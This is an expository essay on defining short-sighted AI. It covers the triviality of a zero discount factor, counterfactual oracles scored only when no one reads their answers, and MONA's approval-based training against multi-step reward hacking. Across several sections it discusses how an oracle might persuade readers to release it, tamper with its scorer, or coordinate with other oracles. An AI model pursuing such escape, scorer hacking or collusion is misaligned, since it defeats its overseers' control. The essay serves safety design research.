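# Defining a short-sighted AI by limiting what its reward may depend on

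## Why a zero discount factor does not make an agent short-sighted

A myopic AI agent gives weight only to the near-term effects of its actions. Interest in building such agents comes from a worry that an agent with a stake in distant rewards might have reason to behave well now in order to get something else later, or to take several harmless-looking steps towards a result that its designers would have refused outright. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent that never makes such trades should have no motive to deceive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gains undeserved reward through several steps that work only in combination.

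The usual exact definition of short-sightedness comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. Under this definition, a system is short-sighted if its designer sets one number, the discount factor, to zero. But this setting rules out almost no behaviour unless someone also restricts what the score may depend on. The main proposals for short-sighted AI are essentially proposals for such restrictions.

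### States, rewards and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learner, called the agent, is in a state, which describes its situation and includes everything about the past that affects the future. The agent picks an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, produces a new state and a single number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

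Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for the trip home, and −3 if its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

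Many tasks divide into separate episodes, such as games of chess or runs through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and the next begins independently of how the last one finished. Training adds up the reward within an episode and credits it to the actions taken in that episode.

In adding up, training usually gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by it. The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is therefore

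next reward + γ × (the reward after that) + γ² × (the one after that) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late counts as 9, and one that arrives ten steps late counts as about 3.5. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A can-collecting robot with γ = 0 and a low battery would never go home to recharge, since the trip gives no reward and waiting occasionally brings in a can. A robot with a higher γ may make the trip, because on a full battery it can search without risk of running flat.

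The discount factor applies per step, and a step can be any length. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention a system with γ = 0.99, which sounds far-sighted, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13 per cent of its value. A step can also be long. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as lasting until the agent receives a reward, or some response from the environment that it could take into account. An agent that writes an entire business plan before anyone responds has therefore taken one step, and γ = 0 does not limit how much planning goes into that step.

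One more definition carries most of the argument. The Q-function gives, for each action in each state, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards, with the discounting included. It obeys a simple consistency rule, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,a) = the expected value of [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If s′ is terminal, no actions remain, so the second term is zero.

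### What the standard definition fixes

Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", and Knox and Stone call its objective fully myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* instead uses the term "time-limited myopic", which leaves room for other kinds of myopia. Writers on AI safety also use the term *absolute myopia* for an agent that chooses each output to maximise only the next reward.

Absolute myopia is a special case of a slightly more general scheme. Imagine a table with a row for each decision the agent will ever make and a column for each reward it will ever receive. Each cell holds the weight that the decision should give to the reward. For an ordinary discounting agent, each row has a 1 for the decision's own reward, then γ, γ² and so on for later rewards. An agent that counts only the next three rewards has three 1s and then zeros, which makes it myopic in a looser sense. An absolutely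 myopic agent has a single 1 in each row, for the decision's own reward. The definition fails because the table specifies which rewards a decision should count but not how those rewards are computed.

### Foresight inside the reward

Suppose one agent optimally pursues a long-term goal, which can be any reward function with a discount factor close to 1, and let Q be the optimal Q-function for that goal. A second agent has a discount factor of 0 and receives a reward of Q(s,a) whenever it takes action a in state s. The second agent maximizes only its next reward, so in every state it picks the action with the highest Q, which is by definition the best action for the long-term goal. The two agents therefore behave identically, except perhaps in how they break ties.

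This is the triviality objection. If the best way to reach the long-term goal involves hoarding resources or misleading an overseer, the agent with γ = 0 will do so too, while still meeting the definition of myopia. The mathematics is old and undisputed. Sutton and Barto present it as a convenience. With the right value function, they write, "a one-step-ahead search yields the long-term optimal actions", because the value function already takes into account the rewards of all future behaviour.

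An even cruder construction omits the Q-function and gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever the far-sighted agent would have done, and 0 for anything else. *Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges more generally that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

Working systems have long relied on this effect. In a framework called TAMER, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the system learns to predict that signal for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, which amounts to learning with γ = 0. Knox and Stone observe that the learned model of human reward is therefore also an action-value function (Q-function). The trainer can teach the agent to reach a distant goal even though the agent never looks past its next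 reward, but the trainer has to micromanage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes the same division of labour in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which past actions led to a later result. The human does this when giving feedback in the form of values, whereas the agent has to do it when it is rewarded for outcomes.

Knox and Stone also ran an experiment showing that the effect of a discount factor depends heavily on the reward it is used with. They took models of human reward recorded from 19 people, each of whom had trained a γ = 0 agent to drive a simulated car up a hill, and had new agents maximise those models under a range of discount factors. Performance was best at low values and collapsed as γ approached 1. A second study, in a grid of 30 squares with a goal in one of them, suggested why. People tend to praise more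 than they scold, and 86.6 per cent of the trainers had created "positive circuits", loops that an agent could repeat forever, collecting more praise than criticism, without reaching the goal and ending the episode. A γ = 0 agent uses praise only to choose its next move, but a far-sighted agent also counts the praise it expects later, and can collect more by never reaching the goal.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately use the effect this objection describes. Their method, MONA, gives the agent its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects. They acknowledge that an agent optimised one step at a time can learn far-sighted behaviour from such a reward. Defenders and critics of myopic training therefore both accept the construction, but they disagree about what follows from it.

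### The conversion in the other direction

Critics have a converse to add. Let M be any function that assigns a number to every action in every state. It might be a supervisor's approval, or a measure of how closely the action resembles what a human would have done. An agent with γ = 0 that receives M as its reward picks the action with the highest M. Now choose any discount factor γ below 1 and define a new reward:

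R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum again runs over the actions available in the next state, and counts as zero if the episode has ended. A far-sighted agent that maximises the discounted sum of R has exactly the same best actions as the myopic agent that maximises M.

Substituting M for Q in the Bellman equation shows why. The right-hand side becomes the expected value of M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′) + γ max M(s′,a′). The last two terms cancel and leave M(s,a), which is the left-hand side. So M satisfies the same equation as the Q-function of R. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) sets out the standard result that, for continuous rewards on compact state and action spaces, this equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. M is therefore the Q-function of R.

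Adding up the converted rewards along a run of actions shows why the result holds. Each step subtracts the discounted value of the best action available next, and the following step adds back the discounted value of the action the agent takes. If the agent always takes the action with the highest M, these two amounts cancel, and the total is M for the first action. Whenever it takes a worse action, the total falls by the difference. The far-sighted agent therefore does best by taking the action with the highest M at each step, as the myopic agent does.

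A small example shows the conversion in both directions. In state s0, the agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or action B, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s1. In s1, the only action is C, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor for the long-term goal is 0.9.

| Action | Plain reward | Q-value (γ = 0.9) | Reward recovered from the Q-value |
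|---|---|---|---|
| A in s0 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| B in s0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| C in s1 | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 |

Under the plain reward, an agent with γ = 0 compares 1 with 0 and picks A, ignoring the later reward of 10. An agent with γ = 0.9 compares 1 with 9 and picks B. If the Q-values replace the plain rewards, the agent with γ = 0 also compares 1 with 9 and picks B, even though its discount factor is unchanged. Applying the formula to the Q-values recovers the plain rewards exactly, as the last column shows. Someone who watched only the agent's choices could not tell whether it was far-sighted on the plain reward or myopic on the Q-values.

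The equivalence concerns only the best policy, and how an agent learns that policy can differ a good deal. A learner that receives Q-values only has to predict a number for each action, whereas a learner that receives the plain reward has to discover that B leads to the 10. Errors also have different effects. Xu shows that an error in the plain reward can shift the Q-values by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much, which is ten times at γ = 0.9, and that a tiny shift can change the choice when two actions are nearly tied. An error in Q-values given directly to a γ = 0 agent is not magnified in this way before the agent compares its options. The formula also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the process that computes its reward.

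### Why limits on reward can still have content

Myopia is a meaningful term even though every myopic agent can also be described as far-sighted. If we fill M with random numbers, the agent's favourite action in each state is a matter of chance, yet the formula still produces a long-term reward function for which this aimless behaviour is optimal. That is no reason to think the agent has a long-term plan, let alone a dangerous one. A far-sighted description exists because reward functions are so flexible. Whether an agent is dangerous depends on what the numbers in M are and where they came from.

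A more precise reply is that the formula produces a reward that depends on the action itself as well as on the state it leads to. If the designer allows reward to depend only on the outcome, meaning the state in which the agent ends up, the conversion fails for some choices of M.

A household robot can fetch a book through the hall or through a guest's bedroom, and either way it ends in the same state s′, with the book in hand and nothing disturbed. Its owner gives the hall an approval of 1 and the bedroom 0. If m is the highest approval available in s′, the formula assigns the hall a reward of 1 − γm and the bedroom a reward of 0 − γm, so the two rewards differ by exactly 1 at every discount factor. A reward that depends only on outcomes must be the same for both routes. Since everything that happens afterwards is also the same, the two routes have equal Q-values under any such reward, and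 the agent is indifferent between them however far-sighted it is. The approval-trained robot, by contrast, always takes the hall. Because the owner's approval differs between the routes, no outcome-only reward can have that approval as its Q-function.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* independently supports the general principle that limiting a reward function's inputs limits what it can express. It examines rewards that cannot depend on the whole history of the interaction and, for each of three kinds of task, gives examples that no such reward can express.

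A critic could answer the example of the book by including in the robot's state a record of the rooms it has passed through. The two routes would then end in different states, so an outcome-only reward could differ between them and the conversion would work again. This seems right, so a limit on what reward may depend on is meaningful only once somebody has fixed what counts as an outcome and prevented the designer from putting the action back in through the description of the state.

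The example let reward depend only on outcomes, whereas most proposals for myopic AI stop it from depending on some of what happens after the action. The reward can still equal the Q-value under such a rule, because a Q-value is an expectation, and an evaluator who could predict perfectly could assign it immediately. In the worked example, anyone who knows that 10 is waiting in s1 can assign action B a reward of 9 before the agent moves. The rule does stop reward from reflecting consequences that no evaluator can foresee. If only the agent has discovered the 10, an evaluator who scores B without watching what follows will not reward B for leading to it. This restricts what training can reinforce, though sceptics argue that the restriction has large drawbacks and protects against little. Whether the trained model comes to think in a short-sighted way is a separate question.

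The proposed restrictions try to block different ways for an action's effects to influence its reward. A question-answering system can score well by giving a forecast that comes true because people read it, and γ = 0 does not prevent this because the whole effect arrives within a single reward. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI that receives reward only in episodes where no person reads its answer, so its influence on readers cannot raise its score. A second restriction, used in MONA, has an evaluator approve an action on its apparent merits, without seeing how it turns out. A third lets the agent plan freely up to a strict boundary where the episode ends, and excludes everything after that boundary from the sum that training maximises.

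## Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people ask it questions in order to act on the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to reward an oracle for accurate answers without making its reward depend on this influence.

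### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published forecast can change the thing it forecasts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of consumers who read an inflation forecast and adjust their behaviour, which changes inflation. Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves, and Perdomo (2025) revisits this debate in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecast can also make itself true, for instance when a prediction that a company's shares will become worthless frightens away its investors and customers. Researchers now call both effects performative prediction.

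People adapt even to forecasts that have no merit. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants completed the same choice task five times, and after each round saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. Their behaviour varied with how the AI made its predictions, even when they had seen the AI fail repeatedly, and this adaptation made the predictions more accurate. An arbitrary prediction could therefore come to look well founded even though the AI had not improved.

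Setting the discount factor γ to zero does not stop an oracle from publishing a self-fulfilling forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publishes a forecast o, the profit becomes 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of o, or 4.2 + 0.6o. Suppose the oracle loses points equal to the square of its error. If it publishes 6, the profit is 7.8 and it loses 3.24 points. If it publishes 10.5, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and it loses nothing. An oracle with γ = 0 therefore publishes 10.5.

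This company has only one self-confirming forecast. When there are several, the oracle's choice among them decides what happens. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would discourage effort and investment and an answer of 0.9 would encourage them, so either answer would come true. A common scoring rule gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this rule, both answers have the same expected score, about −0.33, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer the startup's success to its failure.

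The score favours certainty. A self-confirming answer of 0.5 would earn only −0.69. As Hudson points out, all the scoring rules that make honest reporting optimal in ordinary forecasting give higher scores, on average, when the outcome is closer to certain. A forecaster with influence can therefore gain by making the world more predictable, in the worst case by killing people, because the dead are easier to predict.

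### How erasure takes the readers out of the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it, after which it would collect the highest possible reward. Operators could remove the incentive to escape by always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but an oracle that never receives a reward has no incentive to be accurate either. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown except on rare occasions when nobody reads the answer and the oracle is scored.

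Once the oracle has given its answer o, a random event called an erasure either occurs or does not. Usually it does not. The operators then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards. When an erasure does occur, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value is known, and scores the answer against that value. The reward is

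R = I_E · S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, such as a share price in three months. E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is the scoring rule.

S has to be a *proper* scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the forecaster states the expected value of F. Negative squared error, −(F − o)², is the usual example. Write m for the expected value of F. The expected score is then

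−(variance of F) − (m − o)²

If the answer has no effect on F, it affects only the last term, which is best when o = m. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a family of such rules. For any strictly convex differentiable function g, the rule g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is proper. Its expected value is the height at m of the tangent line to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the forecaster again does best with o = m.

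In the toy market this reasoning failed because the published answer moved F. The factor I_E repairs it. Every episode without an erasure pays zero whatever the oracle says, so only the erased episodes matter to its choice, and the relevant expectation is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure occurs. Nobody reads the answer in those episodes, so the answer cannot change F:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

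The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade readers to release it, because its reward is zero whenever people read the answer, and there is nobody to persuade in the episodes where it can get a reward.

This is a strong argument because it does not depend on people recognising manipulation or keeping the answers short. Greater intelligence does not weaken it, since it only helps the oracle estimate E(F | E) more accurately. The design also does not limit foresight, since F can be a quantity decades ahead. It escapes the triviality objection because the best answer is E(F | E), whatever that answer would lead its readers to do.

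The argument also requires that the oracle have no influence over whether an erasure occurs. Under negative squared error, every score is zero or less, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so to score zero. The oracle must be unable to influence the automatic scorer, and it must care only about the current episode, since otherwise it might benefit later from a release.

### The experiment with 26 companies

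Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. In an erased episode, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. In any other episode, the public reads the forecast, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of 26 − i plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicted a company's profit from the company's identity and learned only from erased episodes.

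The oracle's error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in the others. For company 20, whose base profit is 6, a fully trained oracle forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once the public has read the forecast. A company with base profit b makes 1.3b after its forecast is published, so each published forecast is about 23 per cent below the actual profit (except for the company that makes nothing either way). If the questions cover all the companies evenly, the mean squared error of the published forecasts works out to about 19. More training would not reduce it, because the oracle already predicts correctly what would happen without a forecast.

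The experiment confirms the algebra for a learner that could send its readers only a single number and had no model of how they would respond. It could not test the more ambitious claim about an oracle clever enough to persuade its readers to release it.

Heitzig objects that an answer scored this way describes the wrong world once somebody reads it, because it assumes that nobody does. Most research on performative prediction has the opposite aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data they bring about. For company 20, that would mean forecasting 10.5. Perdomo shows that such forecasts can always be found efficiently and with strong guarantees of calibration, but adds that they are not always desirable. For example, a forecast of a bank run is perfectly accurate if it causes the run.

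Which number is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. An investor who wants to know what company 20 will earn is better served by 10.5. But someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks hopes that people will act on the answers and so make them false. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses this case to explain why self-fulfilling answers are generally unwelcome. Such a person needs a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning.

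### Supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning rather than rewards and escape. In supervised learning, a system produces an answer, and training adjusts the system to reduce the distance between that answer and a label, the answer it should have given. Dai's version requires that the oracle's answer have no influence on the label. People may look at the question while they prepare the label, but the answer stays in a protected store until the two are compared.

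This much is true of any system trained on an archive of past cases, but an archive goes out of date. The oracle in Dai's version therefore never stops learning, and a random draw, made after it has answered, decides which of its current questions become training cases. "Erasure" means being picked in this draw. Dai credits the reason for this timing to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described the same scheme as "counterfactual oversight". If the oracle cannot predict which cases will count, it cannot distinguish the cases it trains on from those in which people use its answers, so good behaviour on the former should carry over to the latter. The guarantee covers the information available to the oracle when it answers. What happens next still differs, since people read the answer in one case and not in the other, and this difference causes the published error in the toy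 market.

Armstrong has also described a version with no reward or utility function, in which the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. When the operators erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the history. To get a counterfactual forecast, they have the oracle predict the next observation assuming that e has just appeared. The result is a prediction of what would have come next if nobody had seen the oracle's answer. The operators can also ask for a prediction without assuming e, and the gap between the two shows how far publication could move events. For company 20, the predictions would be 6 assuming e and 10.5 without that assumption.

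### Which questions work, and how fast the oracle learns

Every version needs some way to establish the right answer in an erased episode, which limits the questions the oracle can be asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer accurately only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and passes the result to the scorer. The operators must therefore be willing to run the test without seeing the oracle's answer. This may be acceptable for a routine trial, but asking what would happen if a country released a new organism into the wild would mean occasionally releasing the organism without seeing the oracle's prediction.

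The automatic scorer also excludes questions whose answers people must judge. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that the designers believe to be safe. People read its choice and can judge the results. To find a promising research project, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. But self-fulfilling answers are possible again, so this design suits questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

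Learning is slow if erasures are rare. If operators erase one answer in a hundred, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers must answer about 100,000 questions. People will read most of its early, unreliable answers, and critics worry that one of them might be dangerous by accident. Others reply that an untrained system is extremely unlikely to produce a persuasive escape message by chance. The zero rewards for answers that people read also make the evidence about which answers are good very noisy, since the learner sees 99 zeros for every real score. They don't change which answer is best, because on average they scale down every answer's reward by the same factor.

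These problems have practical remedies. Training can skip the episodes without an erasure, as Dai's supervised version does, and the oracle can learn from historical data before anyone relies on it. A single erasure can also cover a batch of questions, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward allows the scores to be added together. Holtman moves the erasures into the planning world, the model the system uses to choose its answers. The system answers as if erasures occurred, so operators never have to withhold a real answer. The quality of the answers then depends on how well the model represents a world without readers, and there are no real erasures to check it against.

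### When there is more than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, though this is the natural thing to do. The oracle whose answer was erased may have predicted that the user would do this. If so, its best answer takes account of the other oracle's published forecast and no longer describes a world without forecasts.

Suppose that in the toy market, the user always responds to an erasure by asking one more oracle about company 20, and then stops. That last oracle forecasts 6. People usually read its answer, which makes the profit 7.8. The oracle before it has to predict the profit when its own answer is erased, so it forecasts about 7.8. When people read that forecast, the profit rises to about 8.9, so with three oracles in line, the first one forecasts about 8.9. With four, the first one forecasts about 9.5. As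 the line gets longer, the first oracle's forecast approaches the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

The simplest remedy is never to repeat an erased question. Another is to score an oracle only when every oracle's answer has been erased. But if each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, two independent erasures coincide only once in 10,000 times. Armstrong also objects that under this second remedy the oracle would be predicting a strange world in which somebody keeps asking and never gets an answer, and that frustrated person's behaviour would shape every forecast.

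Operators can control their own questions, but not other people's oracles. Two investment firms might each run a counterfactual oracle with its own random draws. When one firm erases a forecast, the other firm's forecast still moves the market, so each oracle learns from outcomes the other has influenced. The firms could avoid this by sharing a single random draw, but competitors have little reason to coordinate.

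A more speculative danger is that oracles might cooperate with each other. Suppose some message would persuade people to build a powerful AI that then gives high rewards to oracles, including those whose answers were erased. An oracle gains nothing by sending this message itself, because it gets zero reward whenever people read its answer. But it would gain if another oracle's message got through when its own answer was erased. If it expects similar oracles to reason as it does, it might send the message on the assumption that they will too.

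The online discussion *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* includes the argument that building only one oracle would not prevent this if the oracle is unsure whether others exist. One participant suggests that even an oracle asked only about tomorrow's weather might try it, and that oracles that know less are more vulnerable. The scheme is hard to carry out because the message has to produce the rewarding AI before the erased question is scored, and the oracle must treat its own choice as a guide to what distant oracles do. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to take part.

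### Tampering with the scorer

Wei Dai at first held that erasure rules out self-confirming predictions and reward hacking, provided that only a secure automatic system computing a simple distance handles the answer. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, replied that this assumes too much, because the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle and computes a score from whatever its memory contains, which may not be what its designers intended. If the proposal is just to make the machine very hard to hack, Turner argued, it has the same problem as any attempt to box in a dangerous AI: the operators are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

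Dai answered that the opening is at least much smaller. The operators could keep the answer in a memory buffer, process it as little as possible, and compare it with an independently produced label. Dai suggested that this is surely less risky than letting people read the answer before they score it.

Christiano thought instead that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, does not optimise for hacking the grading system. An oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would escape further correction, but so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way. He therefore thought the danger lay in the kind of model that training happens to produce, and that the problem was hard to separate from that question.

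Dai then explained that training could produce a model that aims to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label, or one that aims to reduce the number the grading machine outputs. The two behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so their scores don't distinguish them. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label, and Dai came to doubt that training would naturally produce an agent that ignores this possibility. He added a note to the original post saying he had changed his mind.

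Turner's objection shows that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's power over people, but make it a condition that the scoring system can't be manipulated. The equation E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) holds only if the answer cannot affect F or the machine's record of F. Erasure stops the answer from affecting them through human readers. Ordinary computer security has to block every other route, which seems reasonable to expect if the oracle is a small network but a lot to expect if it is a superintelligence.

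An oracle that never tampers with the scorer can still do harm if someone else controls the scorer, because the oracle predicts what the scorer will record. Wei Dai describes a case in which the oracle expects a hostile government or a misaligned AI to take over its source of training data. Its most accurate answer is then whatever that party will enter, and that party can choose entries that make the oracle's honest forecasts serve the party's own interests. In a stranger variant, the oracle concludes that it probably lives in a simulation whose operators will alter the data at some chosen moment. Erasing the answer does not prevent the interference in either case, because the interference does not depend on anyone reading the answer.

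### Predictors that gain nothing from their influence

More recent proposals try to let people read every answer without rewarding the predictor for influencing them. Hudson uses competition to do this. Suppose a person can take either of two actions, and asks a predictor how likely each is to produce a result she wants. The true figures are 50 per cent for one action and 25 per cent for the other. If the predictor is honest, she takes the better action, and its expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If it gives 20 per cent for the better action, she takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the predictor gets a higher expected score, −0.56, by lying.

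Hudson's remedy is to consult at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. When the person's choice makes the outcome easier to predict, every predictor's score rises equally, so the gain cancels. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the others. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not become manipulative. When models had already learned to manipulate, the competition removed that behavior faster than merely removing the incentive did. However, the main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

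The Scientist AI programme, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own. Its research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), borrows directly from the counterfactual oracle. Users would ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer has no influence on the world, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. Nobody would actually have to delete it. But if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, the system gives the assumption a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Any answer then fits the training objective, so the system is again free to choose among answers, which the assumption was meant to prevent.

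Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply the restriction to training. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and training may not reward it, or favour one saved version over another, because of the effects of its released answers. They call this consequence-invariant training. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the method as one layer of a wider safety system and contrasts it with the training of current frontier models.

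The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, something that people do to the world from outside, so it can predict that company 20 will earn 7.8 if people publish a forecast of 6. No learning signal passes back through the published answer. If people later record what happened, they can add the observation to the data for a future training run but not for the current one.

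This arrangement needs no erasures, so people can read every answer the system releases, and the Predictor does not have to wait for rare scored episodes. But it lacks the random draw that kept training cases similar to those in use. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that the mechanisms behind future events already appear in the past data.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of an upward move equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast lies between a quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so an unrestricted predictor could push the number towards any target without making a mistake. Consequence-invariance requires the Predictor to treat upward and downward moves as mirror images around zero. It cannot always steer the number towards +5, because at the mirror-image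 positions it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, since that target is its own mirror image.

The proposal is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm, and they acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour. Their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor also assumes that training does not favour dangerous ones for some other reason.

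Someone still has to decide which answer to release when the answer will affect events. In the Scientist AI design, a separate program called the Scaffold looks for a forecast that will remain correct after publication, which for company 20 is 10.5. If several forecasts qualify, as with the founder's startup, the Scaffold still has to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies, but people can audit its code and its written criteria, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

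Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range of values fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the value expected without a forecast to the self-confirming value a user would reach by repeatedly publishing the oracle's answer and asking again. For company 20, the sequence is 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This assumes that the reaction to a published range never falls outside the reactions to the individual values in it. The founder's case is harder. If her chance of success without a forecast is 0.4, the smallest answer that satisfies Heitzig's rule includes the pessimistic 0.1 but leaves out the equally self-fulfilling 0.9. A variant that treats all self-fulfilling values alike reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives her very little information.

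## Rewarding an action before its results are known

Erasure protects an oracle's score because operators can hide an answer from the people it might influence, but they usually can't hide an agent's actions. Once an agent has sent an email or changed a program, some of the effects may raise its later rewards. To keep those effects out of the reward, a designer can use an evaluator's approval as the reward and set it when the agent acts.

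### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human evaluator would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it would play the moves she thinks are good, even if better ones exist. The quality of its decisions therefore depends on the judgment of the agent or the evaluator, whichever is weaker.

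Christiano thought this was worth accepting because mistakes in the design would do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to pursue it against its designers' wishes and to hide that it is doing so. If an approval-directed agent has an apathetic evaluator who rates actions superficially, it does half-hearted work, and she will probably notice. The designers also don't have to settle every question in advance, since the evaluator can judge new kinds of situations as they come up.

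Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method they could test on language models, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

### Three training objectives

Write r₁ for the reward for the agent's current action, r₂ for the next, and so on up to rₙ at the end of the episode. Ordinary training then maximises the expected value of the familiar discounted sum,

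r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

With γ = 0, only r₁ remains. MONA also optimises a single step, but adds a second term to the reward for that step:

r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the action's immediate reward, such as a point for a program that runs, and A₁ is the evaluator's approval. In practice, a single score can represent both.

In their post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues explain why they want all the foresight to come from the evaluator. When training credits earlier actions for a later reward, the agent can learn plans that nobody has thought of, including plans that earn reward in ways the designers would reject. MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn a plan unless the evaluator thinks each step is worth taking.

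The main advantage of rewarding an action before its results are known is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise bad behaviour. The usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice it and change the reward, which fails if the agent's strategy is too obscure for anyone to see what is wrong with it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward when an obscure strategy eventually succeeds. If the strategy's first step looks pointless, the overseer gives that step low approval, even if nobody suspects it is harmful.

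An agent trained this way can still outperform the person it learns from. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would expect to collect if she took over the task right after it. At every step, the agent picks the action that would be best if she finished the task. It could always pick her action, so its choice is never worse than hers by this measure. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that the agent's expected total reward is then at least as high as the expert's, whereas a perfect imitator could only equal her. They assume that the approval is accurate and that training finds the best action.

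### What the evaluator may use

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, but the evaluator can put a great deal of effort into judging the action. Approval can come from a hand-written formula, human ratings, a model that predicts human ratings, or an AI judge that applies written principles. For an important decision, the evaluator could commission a research project or open a prediction market, in which traders bet on how useful the action will be. The rule excludes a common shortcut of scoring each step automatically by working backwards from the final result.

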